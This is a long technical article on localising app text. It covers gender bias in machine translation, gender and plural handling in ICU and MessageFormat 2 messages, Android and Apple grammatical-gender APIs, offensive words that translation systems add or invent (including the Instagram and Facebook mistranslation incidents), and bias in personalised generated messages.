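Basque has no grammatical gender, its pronouns are the same for men and women, and its job titles almost never indicate gender. For *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) prepared 1,827 Basque sentences that mention jobs and translated them into Spanish and French with 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Google Translate and the Basque government's translation service. They then compared the gender of each job title in the translations with employment figures for the Basque Country.

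All the systems favoured masculine titles, most strongly for housekeepers. Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque Country, but the systems used the masculine about 24 times as often as that figure would predict. They also overused the masculine for tailors, receptionists, cashiers and hairdressers, though to a lesser degree. Nurse was the only job that several systems consistently made feminine.

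The models' choices of gender reflected the real workforce to some extent, but with a strong masculine preference. For Spanish, GPT-5's choices had a correlation of 0.49 with the employment figures, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Claude Sonnet 4's had a correlation of 0.19. These are 2025 models, and later ones may do better, but GPT-5's result suggests that the masculine default isn't just a fault of early systems.

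In a second test, Murillo and colleagues translated sentences about men and women into Basque. The quality was nearly the same for both, with a few small exceptions, as expected if most of the trouble comes from having to add a gender.

### Stereotypes in 30 languages

A pure masculine default would give every sentence a masculine ending, whereas with a stereotype the ending depends on what the person is like or does. The default matters for strings such as "Are you sure", which contain almost no information about the reader. A stereotype can affect a sample review such as "I was so emotional when it arrived", because the review describes its writer.

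Rowe and her co-authors separated the two in the largest of these studies. They started with English sentences linked to 16 stereotypes, such as that women are neat or that men are leaders, and translated them into 29 other European languages with Google Translate. Filtering left about 71,000 sentences in 30 languages. Human translators agreed with the gender labels on 96% of a sample.

They then measured how probable 24 models found each sentence with a masculine and with a feminine speaker. The models didn't translate anything. Each pair of sentences received a score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning that the model found the two versions equally likely and higher scores meaning that it preferred the masculine. The final measure is a ratio:

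Stereotype rate = average score for stereotypes about men ÷ average score for stereotypes about women

A model that scored 0.6 on both kinds of sentence would have a rate of 1, even though it clearly preferred the masculine, because the rate reflects only the difference between the two kinds.

On average across the languages, every model scored above 1. The models most strongly associated women with beauty, empathy and neatness, and men with strength, toughness, professionalism and leadership. Three of the 16 stereotypes didn't show up consistently: that women are weak, that men are providers and that men are sexual.

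Larger models had higher stereotype rates in every model family tested, so a larger model can't be assumed to be fairer. Rowe and colleagues think this is because stereotypes are patterns in text, and larger models are better at learning them. The largest model they tested had 14 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), which is small by commercial standards, so the trend may not continue in larger models.

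Instruction tuning didn't reliably reduce stereotyping here, and some tuned models were more stereotyped than their untuned versions. This is compatible with the Italian results because Prior Bias measures how often a model uses masculine forms, while the stereotype rate cancels out that frequency. After tuning, a model could write feminine forms more often but still use them mainly in sentences about tidiness and beauty.

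The Edinburgh team also found that, in some languages, Google Translate had changed a romantic partner's gender to the opposite of the speaker's, which would be a problem in a dating app.

### The cost of correcting translations

*What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024) measured the work of correcting translations, whereas most studies of bias in translation score the output and leave out the people who have to use it. Its 88 participants, a mix of professional translators and Italian high-school students, corrected Google Translate's output in Italian, Spanish and German. For each set of 250 English sentences, they produced one version in which the people were women and another in which they were men. Nobody edited the same sentence twice, so practice couldn't explain a difference between the versions.

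The feminine versions took an average of 2 hours 27 minutes across the six sets, and the masculine ones 1 hour 8 minutes. The feminine versions needed about 3.2 times as much editing, although the paper's summary gives the figure as four. Participants had to change 221 of 250 sentences to make them feminine and 64 to make them masculine.

The gap was smallest where the English already made the gender clear, at 2 hours 58 minutes against 2 hours 11 minutes. It was widest in German sentences with no clue about gender, at 2 hours 12 minutes against 30 minutes. The students worked faster than the professionals but had a wider gap in Italian, apparently because they fixed only the gendered words.

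Savoldi and colleagues also estimated the cost of the extra editing. Under a common scheme in which the price rises with the amount of editing, the average Italian set would cost €203 in the feminine and €177 in the masculine, so the customer would pay about 14% more for the feminine. If the price depends only on the number of words, both versions cost €177 and the translator isn't paid for the extra work. The usual automatic scores for gender bias correlated only weakly with editing effort.

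Every sentence in the study mentioned a person whose gender the translation had to show. Most app strings don't mention such a person, so the difference over a whole string file would be far smaller. It would matter most to a team that keeps separate masculine and feminine versions of its strings, or to a woman who translates her profile with a product's built-in translator.

### Can the masculine include everyone?

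A serious objection to much of this evidence is that Spanish and French also conventionally use the masculine for mixed groups and for people of unknown gender. Grammarians call this form unmarked, meaning that speakers use it when they don't intend to specify gender. On this view, "¿Está seguro?" doesn't imply that the reader is a man, and a system that writes it is following the rules of Spanish.

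The counts of bias depend partly on whether annotators treat the masculine as neutral. Rescigno and her co-authors instruct them not to, but someone who accepts the generic masculine could regard many of TowerInstruct's 215 masculine choices as ordinary Italian. For Dutch, Hackenbuchner and her co-authors made the opposite decision and counted a job title as neutral if the main dictionary lists it for all genders.

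None of these studies asked readers how they interpret "seguro". Jimeno's complaint shows that at least one Spanish speaker read the Windows message as addressed to men, but not how many others read it that way or how many never notice the ending.

Even so, the objection doesn't justify a translation that ignores "she", and it applies better to groups than to individuals. Ngo and colleagues argue that a conventional default is unsuitable for sentences like "I am Ukrainian", because the speaker has a known gender that the translation should show. The same reasoning seems to apply to "Are you sure", which an app asks one person at a time, and even more to an "I'm sure" button, where the user is the speaker.

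The systems also don't consistently follow the convention of using the masculine when a person's gender is unknown. They use it for mechanics but make some receptionists and nurses feminine. Someone who sees a feminine nurse and a masculine doctor in the same clinic app, when the English gave no gender for either, has good reason to think that the masculine means a man.

Companies that want to avoid the generic masculine can still use it without noticing. Proton's *Guidance for Spanish*, a guide for translators of the company's email and privacy apps, advises avoiding the masculine singular where possible when someone's gender is unknown. But its section on capital letters gives "Estimado usuario" ("Dear user", in the masculine) as the model opening for an email.

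## Designing strings so that no gender has to be guessed

Developers can avoid guessing by rewording a string so that nothing in it depends on gender, storing a version for each gender, or asking users how they want the app to address them. Storing versions usually requires asking as well, because the app has to know which one to show. Rewording requires no information about anyone, so it makes sense to try it first.

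### Rewording the sentence

The log-out question, "¿Está seguro de que quiere cerrar sesión?", can drop "seguro" and become "¿Quiere cerrar sesión?" ("Do you want to log out?"). "¿Seguro que quiere cerrar sesión?", the pattern Jimeno suggested to Microsoft, keeps the word in a fixed phrase that is the same for everyone, though a reviewer searching the file for masculine adjectives may flag the phrase by mistake. If the confirmation button reads "Estoy seguro" ("I'm sure"), the team can change it to name the action, "Cerrar sesión".

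The team could also shorten the English to "Log out?" before anyone translates it. This would help in French and Italian too, because it would remove the word "sure".

Translators can often avoid guessing a gender by replacing an adjective with a noun. *Gender in Video Games* (Rivas Ginel and Theroine, 2024) collects French examples from games. In one, "If you're not afraid" became "si vous n'avez pas peur", literally "if you don't have fear". In another, the translator used the impersonal pronoun "on" to avoid choosing between "ils" and "elles" (masculine and feminine "they").

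Rivas Ginel and Theroine also recommend the polite "vous" to avoid gender, but it isn't enough by itself because other words in the sentence can still show gender. In Android Developers' *Personalize your app's UI with grammatical gender*, Google translates "You are subscribed to..." as "Vous êtes abonné à..." for a man and "Vous êtes abonnée à..." for a woman.

Google's neutral version, "Abonnement à... activé" ("Subscription to... enabled"), no longer addresses the reader and sounds more like a status report. In Apple's *Unlock the power of grammatical agreement* (2023), an engineer calls neutral wording good practice but says that gendered wording feels more personal and natural. Neutral wording takes almost nothing away from the log-out question but may make a warm greeting less personal.

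A model may not find the neutral wording on its own. GPT-4o rarely did in Spanish, even when Hackenbuchner and colleagues asked for every alternative. However, their sentences were about people with job titles, which are harder to neutralise than a question to the reader. Giving the model the preferred wording probably helps. Apple suggests keeping translation guidance in a file called TRANSLATION.md, which Xcode's agents can read when they translate. A team could put "¿Seguro que…?" there so that the agent can use it in strings added later.

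### A Polish message in full

Suppose a file-sharing app has the notification "{name} updated {count} files". English needs two versions, for "1 file" and "2 files". In Polish, the past-tense verb also depends on the person's gender: a man "zaktualizował" and a woman "zaktualizowała". The noun changes with the number, and Polish has four plural categories, which Unicode's *Matchers* illustrates with the word for "week". For "file" they are:

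| Category | Numbers | Form |
|---|---|---|
| one | 1 | plik |
| few | 2–4, 22–24, 32–34 and so on | pliki |
| many | 0, 5–21, 25–31 and so on | plików |
| other | Fractions such as 1.5 | pliku |

Many programs handle such messages with ICU, a set of software libraries from Unicode, the organisation that maintains the standard for digital text. In an ICU message, "select" chooses a branch by a value such as gender, and "plural" chooses one by the category of a number:

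```
{gender, select,
  female {{count, plural,
    one   {{name} zaktualizowała {count} plik.}
    few   {{name} zaktualizowała {count} pliki.}
    many  {{name} zaktualizowała {count} plików.}
    other {{name} zaktualizowała {count} pliku.}
  }}
  male {{count, plural,
    one   {{name} zaktualizował {count} plik.}
    few   {{name} zaktualizował {count} pliki.}
    many  {{name} zaktualizował {count} plików.}
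    other {{name} zaktualizował {count} pliku.}
  }}
  other {{count, plural,
    one   {{name}: zaktualizowano {count} plik.}
    few   {{name}: zaktualizowano {count} pliki.}
    many  {{name}: zaktualizowano {count} plików.}
    other {{name}: zaktualizowano {count} pliku.}
  }}
}
```

If Anna has chosen feminine forms and updates five files, the program first takes the "female" branch. Five belongs to the category "many", so her colleagues see "Anna zaktualizowała 5 plików." If the app has no gender recorded for Sam, it uses the last branch, which has an impersonal verb: "Sam: zaktualizowano 5 plików", roughly "Sam: 5 files updated".

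Three gender branches with four plural categories each make twelve variants. Users will never see three of these, because the "other" lines are for fractions and the number of files is always whole, but ICU still requires an "other" line in each gender branch. If the message also said that a colleague had commented on the files, the second past-tense verb would need its own three gender branches, bringing the total to 36.

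A shorter message could put only the feminine ending "-a" in a branch and share the rest of the sentence. Unicode's *Formatting Messages* advises against this, because translators may not understand how the fragments fit together or how much of the sentence they can change. It recommends putting the plural inside the gender choice and writing a full sentence in every branch. A translator who could fill in only an ending couldn't have written the impersonal version for Sam.

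A single reworded string can replace all twelve variants: "{name} – zaktualizowane pliki: {count}" ("Anna – updated files: 5"). It works for any person and any number. It reads like a log entry, which is fine in an activity list but rather cold in an app for sharing family photos.

### What a model must preserve

A model translating this message has to translate the sentences inside the branches and leave the structure around them alone. Localizely's *Learn how to translate ICU messages* tells translators to keep the commas and type words such as "plural" unchanged. The model must also keep the names of the values and branches, and add "few" and "many" branches, which the English message doesn't have.

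A single missing brace is enough to cause an error, according to Matecat's *ICU support*. FormatJS's *ICU syntax*, the guide to a JavaScript library for these messages, warns that a "select" without "other" also causes an error. Other mistakes leave the message valid, so the app runs normally but displays the wrong text.

| The model's mistake | What happens |
|---|---|
| Drops a closing brace | Syntax error |
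| Leaves out "other" in the gender choice | Error |
| Changes {name} to {imię} | An error or a raw placeholder on screen, depending on the software |
| Translates the branch name "female" as "kobieta" | No error; women get the impersonal wording |
| Keeps only the English categories "one" and "other" | No error; "Anna zaktualizowała 5 pliku", which is ungrammatical |
| Puts the masculine verb in the "female" branch | No error; women get the masculine |

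The last mistake would defeat the purpose of the design, and a syntax check alone would miss it. Apple says Xcode always tells its translation agents which plural variants a language needs but describes no equivalent for gender, so someone who reads Polish still has to compare the branches.

### Support on current platforms

MessageFormat 2 is Unicode's newer standard for such messages. It replaces the nested braces with a flat list, in which each variant has its own line. The Polish message begins like this, and nine more lines complete it:

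```
.input {$gender :string}
.input {$count :number}
.match $gender $count
female one  {{{$name} zaktualizowała {$count} plik.}}
female few  {{{$name} zaktualizowała {$count} pliki.}}
female many {{{$name} zaktualizowała {$count} plików.}}
```

An asterisk matches any value, and every message needs a fallback variant. The new format makes the variants easier to read but doesn't reduce their number, and the app still has to supply the gender.

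Unicode's *MessageFormat 2* page lists the standard as built into ICU's C and Java libraries, with JavaScript to follow "soon". In May 2025, the JavaScript proposal from TC39 (2025), the committee that maintains the language, was still at Stage 1, an early step towards adoption. The core of the format is stable, but Unicode is still adjusting details. In October, Unicode's *CLDR 49 Release Note* (2026) marked two more formatting functions as stable and dropped a draft option. The release also updated plural or ordinal rules for eight languages, including Spanish and French but not Polish.

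Android's Grammatical Inflection API, introduced with Android 14, lets an app keep separate string files for different grammatical genders. A Spanish app could put "¿Está segura…?" in a feminine file, "¿Está seguro…?" in a masculine one and "¿Seguro que…?" in the ordinary Spanish file. Android shows the ordinary version if the app has no version for the user's chosen gender, so only strings that vary by gender need to be in the extra files.

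The API covers only the person looking at the screen. It could help with "You updated 5 files" but not with a notification about Anna on a colleague's phone. For text about other people, Android Developers points to ICU's "select".

Apple's approach is to have the system change the words. A developer marks the word that should vary, as in this example from Apple's *TermOfAddress*:

```
^[They](referentConcept: 1) liked your post.
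```

If the app gives the system a masculine term of address for the person who liked the post, the system displays "He liked your post." The built-in terms are masculine, feminine and neutral, and developers can define others, such as "xey", by listing the pronoun's forms. A related feature, automatic grammar agreement, changes adjectives and other words to match a noun or the user's own term of address.

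This spares translators from writing dozens of variants, but only in languages that the system can inflect. Apple's *Build multilingual-ready apps* (2024) lists German, English, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi and Korean. Polish wasn't among them, so a Polish app would have needed the written-out variants. Apps can use *NSInflectionRule* to check whether the system supports a language.

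### Asking users

An app can ask "How should we address you?" during setup or in its settings. This question is narrower than "What is your gender?" and provides all the information the grammar requires. Inferring the answer from a first name would still mean guessing the user's gender.

Android and Apple both limit apps' access to the form of address a user has chosen. An Android phone can have a system-wide setting, but according to Android Developers' *GrammaticalInflectionManager*, only privileged, preinstalled apps may read it. Other apps have to ask the user themselves. Android then keeps the user's answer when the app restarts and includes it in backups if the user has turned them on. On Apple devices, users can set a term of address for the whole system. Apple's *userMorphology* returns "unspecified" if they haven't set one or have chosen not to share it with the app.

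Even an app that asks users their gender needs neutral wording, because some users won't answer. For an app with only a few gendered strings, rewording them all may be easier than adding a question, a setting and extra translations. The extra translations also need checking, and the feminine ones took longer to correct in the study by Savoldi and colleagues.

The privacy risk depends on who sees the gendered text. "¿Está segura…?" appears on the user's own screen, whereas "Anna zaktualizowała 5 plików" appears on her colleagues' screens. Someone who hasn't come out as transgender at work might welcome the first and be harmed by the second. An app that uses the same answer about gender for both should say so when it asks, or offer separate settings.

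For an invented person, the team can decide the gender and tell the translator, but this often goes wrong. In a survey cited by Rivas Ginel and Theroine, only about 15% of 620 game translators had access to the game they were translating. One translator recalled a female character who wrote letters to someone she loved. For six months his team didn't know whether the recipient was a man or a woman, and they settled on a man. Two months before release, the studio told them that the recipient was non-binary.

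### Non-binary users, readability and local norms

Masculine and feminine versions alone leave non-binary users with two wrong choices. A neutral option helps but may not have an obvious grammatical form. Apple notes that some terms of address don't exist in every language. Polish has a neuter verb form, "zaktualizowało", but speakers mostly use it for things and young children, so it would be a poor default for an adult who hasn't asked for it. The impersonal version is safer, although users who pick "neutral" then appear only as a name followed by a colon.

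Paired forms such as "seguro/a" avoid the need to ask the user's gender, but they still name only two genders and take up space on a small screen. New endings, as in "segure", include everyone but may confuse or irritate readers who don't know them. Whether a bank's customers would accept such a form depends on where they live, and a reviewer in Madrid might judge it differently from one in Buenos Aires. Rewording the string to leave out the gendered word largely avoids the dispute, because "¿Quiere cerrar sesión?" is ordinary Spanish everywhere.

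At the *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies (GITT 2026)*, Decock presented survey experiments on how new gender-neutral pronouns in Dutch, French and Norwegian affect comprehension and how much readers like the text. She treats using a pronoun for a particular non-binary person separately from using it for people in general. An app should make the same distinction, since it can use "xey" as a courtesy to someone who chose it without adopting it as house style for every user.

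Measuring gender neutrality in translation is itself a research problem. At the *3rd Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies (GITT 2025)*, Piergentili and colleagues proposed using a language model to evaluate it on a large scale.

Other researchers have the software ask the user when the gender is unclear. Měchura's Fairslator, also presented at the 2026 workshop, works alongside any translation system. It looks for ambiguities in the source, asks the user what was meant and rewrites the translation to match. It currently handles translations from English into German, French, Czech and Irish, and Měchura describes it as a proof of concept that he plans to rebuild.

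A user translating a message from one person to another can answer Fairslator's question, but a developer translating a log-out screen can't, because "you" means everyone who uses the app. The question would still be useful as a warning that the string needs rewording or a version for each gender.

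## Offensive words introduced by translation

A translation can introduce offensive language, such as an insult, obscenity or threat, that has no counterpart in the source text. Researchers call this added toxicity. An insult that was already in the English doesn't count, because a translation that keeps it is accurate.

### Wrong words and invented passages

Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, trace added toxicity to two causes, one of which is a wrong word choice. When their system translated "Hi! I'm a gangly child" into Catalan, it replaced "gangly" with an insult close to "bastard". The rest of the sentence was fine, and anyone who reads both languages can see which word is wrong.

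The other cause is hallucination, in which the model invents a passage that matches nothing in the source. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Dinka, a language of South Sudan. The original sentence was a recommendation to test patients with a fever. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, began its English translation with "People are lazy, foolish, and full of anger and hatred".

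A comment beside the string or an approved translation for a difficult word may prevent a wrong word choice. Neither is likely to help much if the model barely knows the language and invents whole passages.

It can be hard to tell whether a translation system invented an offensive word or mistranslated a word in the source. Costa-jussà and colleagues estimated how much each translated word depended on the source sentence, as opposed to the words the system had already written. They treated a share below 40% as a sign of invention. About 54% of the offensive words fell below 40%, but so did about 45% of the inoffensive ones, so the measure can't determine whether a particular word was invented.

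### Isolated words, brand names and regional meanings

Models can easily mistranslate interface labels, which often appear without a surrounding sentence. Suppose a sewing app has a button labelled "Dummy", for the figure that displays the clothes. A model given only the label might translate it into Spanish as "Tonto" ("fool"). A model can also introduce an offensive word by leaving it untranslated. A German drawing app might offer the line widths "Dünn", "Mittel" and "Dick" (thin, medium and thick), and a model that mistakes "Dick" for a name would keep it in the English menu.

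Brand names are often made-up words, so there may be no meaning to translate. In the 2022 study, nonsense words led to offensive translations more often than any other category, at 3.0%, compared with 1.5% for words about sexual orientation and 0.4% for words about disability. The researchers didn't test real brand names, but these could plausibly have the same problem. Developers can tell the model to leave a name unchanged, but someone who speaks the other language still has to check that the name isn't rude in it.

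A word can also be harmless in one country and obscene in another. "Coger un taxi" is an ordinary way to say "take a taxi" in Madrid, but "coger" is vulgar in Mexico and Argentina. An app that uses one Spanish translation for all countries would do better with "tomar un taxi".

Words for groups of people need particular care, since they often stand alone in profile menus. Costa-jussà and colleagues put each of these words into an average of about 780 English sentences. "Queer" was translated offensively in 374 sentences in Kinyarwanda, 218 in French, 201 in Basque and 24 in Catalan. The same system translated the word acceptably in some sentences and offensively in others, so a team that has checked it on one screen can't assume it will be acceptable on another.

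### Counting offensive words in 164 languages

The 2022 study used a method from No Language Left Behind, a Meta project that built a translation system for 200 languages. The project's translators compiled a list of swear words, insults, sexual terms and common hate speech for each language, mostly by translating an English list. A program then flagged any translation that contained a listed word as a separate word, so it didn't flag "assistant" for containing "ass". The method is easy to inspect because every flag is tied to a particular word.

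The project found few offensive words when it translated formal sentences. Costa-jussà and colleagues wanted a harder test, so they used 472,991 short English sentences about people, such as "I am a disabled parent." None of the English sentences contained a listed word. The team translated them into 164 languages with one of the project's models and sorted the translation directions (pairs of source and target language) by the share of translations flagged:

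- high: above 0.5%
- medium: 0.1% to 0.5%
- low: below 0.1%

The rates ranged from 0% to 5%, and all but 13 languages were below 1%. The 5% maximum partly reflects the team's decision to remove languages with higher rates, because it judged their word lists faulty. It also left out 27 languages, including Hindi, Thai and Kannada, because the program couldn't reliably separate their words.

Native speakers then checked the flagged sentences in eight translation directions. Traditional Chinese had no flagged sentences. The last column below is the number of confirmed cases divided by the number of sentences translated.

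| Language | Flagged | Confirmed as offensive | Confirmed per 10,000 translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 4,951 | 105 |
| Basque | 4,802 | 4,757 | 101 |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 1,827 | 39 |
| French | 898 | 897 | 19 |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 765 | 16 |
| Catalan | 158 | 158 | 3 |
| Simplified Chinese | 49 | 20 | 0.4 |

Translation did introduce offensive words, far more in some languages than in others. The word lists used to flag them were unreliable in places, and more than half the flags in Simplified Chinese were false alarms, typically words that are offensive only in some contexts.

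It's harder to say how much the lists missed. The speakers also read up to 300 unflagged translations per language and found offensive words in at most 2.9% of them, but they were told to count only other forms of words already on the list, such as a missing plural. Insults that weren't on the list in any form, or that were made of ordinary words, didn't count.

The worst results were mostly in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models. Of the six languages with a rate of added toxicity above 2%, four were low-resource, including Yoruba and a variety of Dinka. The other two were Indonesian and Tswana. A language's general translation quality, measured on other sentences, had almost no correlation with its rate of added toxicity (−0.06). A good overall quality score is therefore weak evidence that a translation system won't add offensive words.

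Every sentence in this test mentioned a kind of person, often one people commonly insult. Most buttons and error messages don't mention people, so I expect much lower rates in an ordinary string file, even with a system this old.

### Comparing a translation with its source

Meta's more recent method does not use word lists. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) describe a translation system released in March 2026 that covers more than 1,600 languages in *Omnilingual MT*. To check it for added toxicity, they trained OmniTOX, a classifier that scores how likely a sentence is to be offensive, and applied it to both the source and the translation.

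1. OmniTOX gives each text a raw score. A score of 0 means a 50% chance that the text is toxic, and lower scores mean a smaller chance.
2. The classifier scores some languages higher than others even when the text is harmless. The team therefore subtracts the language's average score on a set of harmless sentences written by professionals.
3. The added toxicity is the difference between the two adjusted scores:

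   Added toxicity = (translation score − its language's average) − (source score − its language's average)

4. The method flags the translation only if the added toxicity exceeds a threshold and OmniTOX also gives the translation more than a 20% chance of being toxic.

Suppose the average score is −5 for English and −4 for Spanish, and the threshold is 2. An English string scores −4.5, which is 0.5 above average, and its Spanish translation scores 1, which is 5 above average. The added toxicity is 4.5, and a raw score of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of being toxic, so the method flags the translation. If another string goes from −6 in English to −2.5 in Spanish, the added toxicity is 2.5, which also exceeds the threshold. But the method doesn't flag it, because −2.5 corresponds to only about an 8% chance of being toxic. The 20% condition is meant to exclude differences between two texts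 that are both almost certainly harmless.

The team tested two of its own models and two older ones on 207 languages. All the flagging rates were below 1.5%.

| System | Flagged when translating into English | Flagged when translating from English |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200, from No Language Left Behind | 1.10% | 0.07% |
| Gemma 3, a general Google model | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| OMT-NLLB, new | 0.69% | 0.04% |
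| OMT-LLaMA, new | 0.52% | 0.06% |

Alastruey and colleagues conclude that none of the systems adds a meaningful amount of toxicity. That is encouraging, but a flagged translation does not necessarily contain added toxicity. The team chose thresholds that about 5% of harmless translations would exceed, and relied on the 20% condition to remove many of those false alarms. The remaining flags could all be false alarms too, because the evaluation was entirely automatic.

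OmniTOX can also miss offensive translations. The team could test it in only 30 languages, where it scored a toxic sentence higher than a harmless one about 86% of the time. English and Spanish made up about 40% of its training examples, so it may be worse at recognising insults in other languages. That could partly explain the very low rates when translating from English, the direction that matters most to many app developers.

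The measured rate also depends on the test sentences, and Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be too harmless to trigger much added toxicity. At a rate of 0.06%, an app with 10,000 translated strings would get six flags. All six flagged strings could be harmless, and one of the other 9,994 could contain a real insult that was missed.

### Inventions in low-resource languages

Bansal and colleagues found much worse failures in the same year when they translated 2,100 sentences, mostly about COVID-19, between English and 36 other languages. Their latest tests, in May and June 2026, covered Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, three GPT models, a Gemini model and a Claude model. All of them handled widely used languages such as Spanish and Hindi well, but the language models often invented their translations in Dinka and in Kanuri, a language spoken around Lake Chad.

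Many of the invented meanings were religious, possibly because religious writing makes up a large share of the available text in many small languages. GPT-4o, for example, turned the Nigerian Fulfulde for "since you have a fever" into an instruction to prepare a mat for prayer. Other invented meanings were dangerous, as when Gemini turned a Dinka sentence about antiseptic soap into one about killing people. The researchers also describe some of the output as racist or sexist, although the examples they print are aggressive, violent or misleading.

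The paper doesn't report how often translations contained offensive words that weren't in the original. The closest figure comes from four people who each rated the same 42 Dinka sentences that Gemini had translated into English. Each rater put between 38% and 60% of the translations in the worst category, which covers nonsense and dangerous mistakes as well as insults. For Hindi, the figure was never above 2.4%.

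These results are compatible with Meta's low flagging rates. An average over 207 languages can hide a high rate in one of them. If a system added toxicity to 20% of its Dinka translations and to none in any other language, the average would be about 0.1%. A translation can also be useless without being offensive. In Alastruey and colleagues' human evaluation of Hausa-to-Kanuri translation, most translations from both the new system and the one it was compared with got the lowest possible score.

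Apart from Gemma, the models Meta tested were built for translation, whereas Bansal and colleagues found the invented offensive content in general-purpose models. Bansal's group used cheap, fast versions of Gemini and Claude and turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning, so stronger models or settings might do better. They didn't do the same close reading of Google Translate's or Microsoft's output.

The type of text may also explain some of the difference. Meta's test sentences and the pandemic sentences were both harmless, but invented insults were especially common in snippets of conversation between doctors and patients. A snippet like "Since you have a fever" is short and lacks context, much like an interface string. However, the close reading covered only translations into English. The study did not check for invented insults in translations from English into Dinka, the direction needed to translate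 an English app.

OpenAI's content filter blocked 34% of GPT-5.4-mini's translations from Dinka and 27% from Lingala, a language of central Africa. The researchers couldn't tell whether the filter was blocking hateful text the model had invented or harmless text by mistake. Claude declined to translate 45% of the sentences into Dinka, often explaining that it didn't know the language well enough. A refusal is better than an invented threat, but an automated tool could save the explanation as the text of a button.

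If no available system handles a language well, a team without a qualified translator may do better to leave the strings untranslated. An Android app then shows them in its default language, which is inconvenient for people who don't read that language but doesn't expose them to an insult introduced by translation.

### "Terrorist" in Instagram profiles

Added toxicity has also reached the public in translations from Arabic, a widely used language. In October 2023, an Instagram user's profile contained the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and the Arabic phrase "alhamdulillah" ("praise be to God"). The BBC's *Instagram sorry for adding 'terrorist' to some Palestinian user bios* reports that people who clicked "see translation" read "Praise be to God, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom". The user, who wasn't Palestinian, was testing the feature after a Palestinian friend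 told him about the problem. He said the mistranslation had been up for at least three hours.

Nothing in the profile mentioned terrorism or fighting, so Instagram had added the accusation rather than mistranslated a word. According to 404 Media's *Instagram ‘Sincerely Apologizes’ For Inserting ‘Terrorist’ Into Palestinian Bio Translations*, the user tried the Arabic phrase by itself, and Instagram correctly translated it as "Thank God". The accusation appeared only when the profile also identified its owner as Palestinian.

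Meta, which owns Instagram, apologised and fixed the translations, but six days later it still hadn't explained the cause. Two researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology told 404 Media that the system had probably learned the association from racist text online. The user's test fits that explanation, but the researchers stressed that they couldn't be certain without knowing which model Instagram used.

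A word list might not have caught this. "Terrorist" is an ordinary word in news reports, and a list that included it would flag many accurate translations. Comparing the translation with its source seems more promising, because the accusation appears only in the translation.

### A false report of a death on Facebook

A translation can do serious harm without containing an offensive word. In July 2025, Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a tribute in Kannada to the actress B. Saroja Devi, who had just died. *Meta apologises for wrong translation that declared Indian chief minister dead* (Yasmin, 2025) reports that Facebook's English translation said the chief minister himself had "passed away yesterday". After Meta corrected the translation on Facebook, the one on Instagram still described Saroja Devi as paying her last respects.

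Meta apologised and blamed an error by its translation model, according to The Week's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue*. The state government asked the company to suspend automatic translation from Kannada until it became more reliable. The false sentence contained no slur or insult, so it wasn't added toxicity, and a search for offensive words would not have flagged it. Detectors for critical errors, which look for dangerous changes of meaning, suit such cases better.

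The way Facebook displayed the translation made the mistake worse. Instagram users had to ask for a translation of a profile, but Facebook often showed translated posts by default, Siddaramaiah said in a statement quoted in The Siasat Daily's *Translation tool incorrectly declares CM Siddaramaiah dead, Meta apologises*. Readers had to select "See original" to find the Kannada text, and people who wrote posts couldn't turn off translation for their readers.

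Some readers didn't realise they were reading a machine translation. Factly's *CM Siddaramaiah’s office didn’t announce his death* describes people sharing a screenshot and joking that the chief minister's office needed English teachers.

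## Messages tailored to a user's name, age or gender

An ordinary string has the same wording for everybody because its writer doesn't know who will read it. A feature that generates text at run time may have access to a lot of information about the reader. For example, a fitness app might put each user's name, age and gender into the prompt for a morning reminder. The reminder needs almost none of this, but a model tends to treat everything in the prompt as relevant. It may suggest a gentle walk to a woman of 67 and challenge a man of 25 to beat his record, even if she runs marathons and he has a bad knee.

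Personalization is explicit when the prompt states a detail about the user, as in "female, 67", and inferred when the model guesses it from clues such as a first name, writing style or earlier requests. A developer can find explicit personalization by reading the prompt. Inferred personalization is harder to find because the model can write text for a woman even when the prompt doesn't state the user's gender.

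### Messages aimed at a stated group

Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 write 50-word messages urging people to support either fossil fuels or clean energy. The simpler prompts gave only a gender, one of four age groups and the position to promote, which produced 16 messages per model. The fuller prompts added a region of the US and a theme such as patriotism or human health, which produced 440 messages per model.

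Some messages named the target group. Mistral opened one with "Men aged 45–64", and Llama greeted "Northeast ladies 65+". In an app, such a line would show users which category the company had put them in. Other messages added an interest that nobody had mentioned. For example, Mistral told a man over 65 that clean energy would save him money for fishing trips. GPT-4o used "adventure" and "innovator" disproportionately for men, and "comfort", "home" and "warm" for women.

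To compare how forceful the messages were, Islam devised the Persuasion Bias Index, which adds three terms:

Persuasion Bias Index = agency + certainty + 0.1 × number of commands

Agency = (high-agency verbs − low-agency verbs) ÷ (high-agency verbs + low-agency verbs)

Certainty = (certain words − hedges) ÷ (certain words + hedges)

The program takes high-agency verbs, which present someone as active and in control, from an existing word list. Words that count as certain include "will" and "must", and hedges include "might" and "could". Agency and certainty each range from −1 to 1, and a message with none of the relevant words scores 0. The program multiplies the command term by 0.1 so that it doesn't outweigh the other two.

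Take the notification "You will save money. Switch today." If neither verb is on the agency list, it gets 0 for agency, 1 for certainty and 0.1 for its one command, so its index is 1.1. Changing "will" to "might" brings the index down to −0.9. Since one word can move a short message by two whole points, the index is only useful as an average over many messages. These are the averages for the fuller version of the task:

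| Model | Certainty, women | Certainty, men | Index, women | Index, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.19 | −0.06 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.32 | −0.18 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Mistral Large 2.1 | −0.26 | −0.14 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

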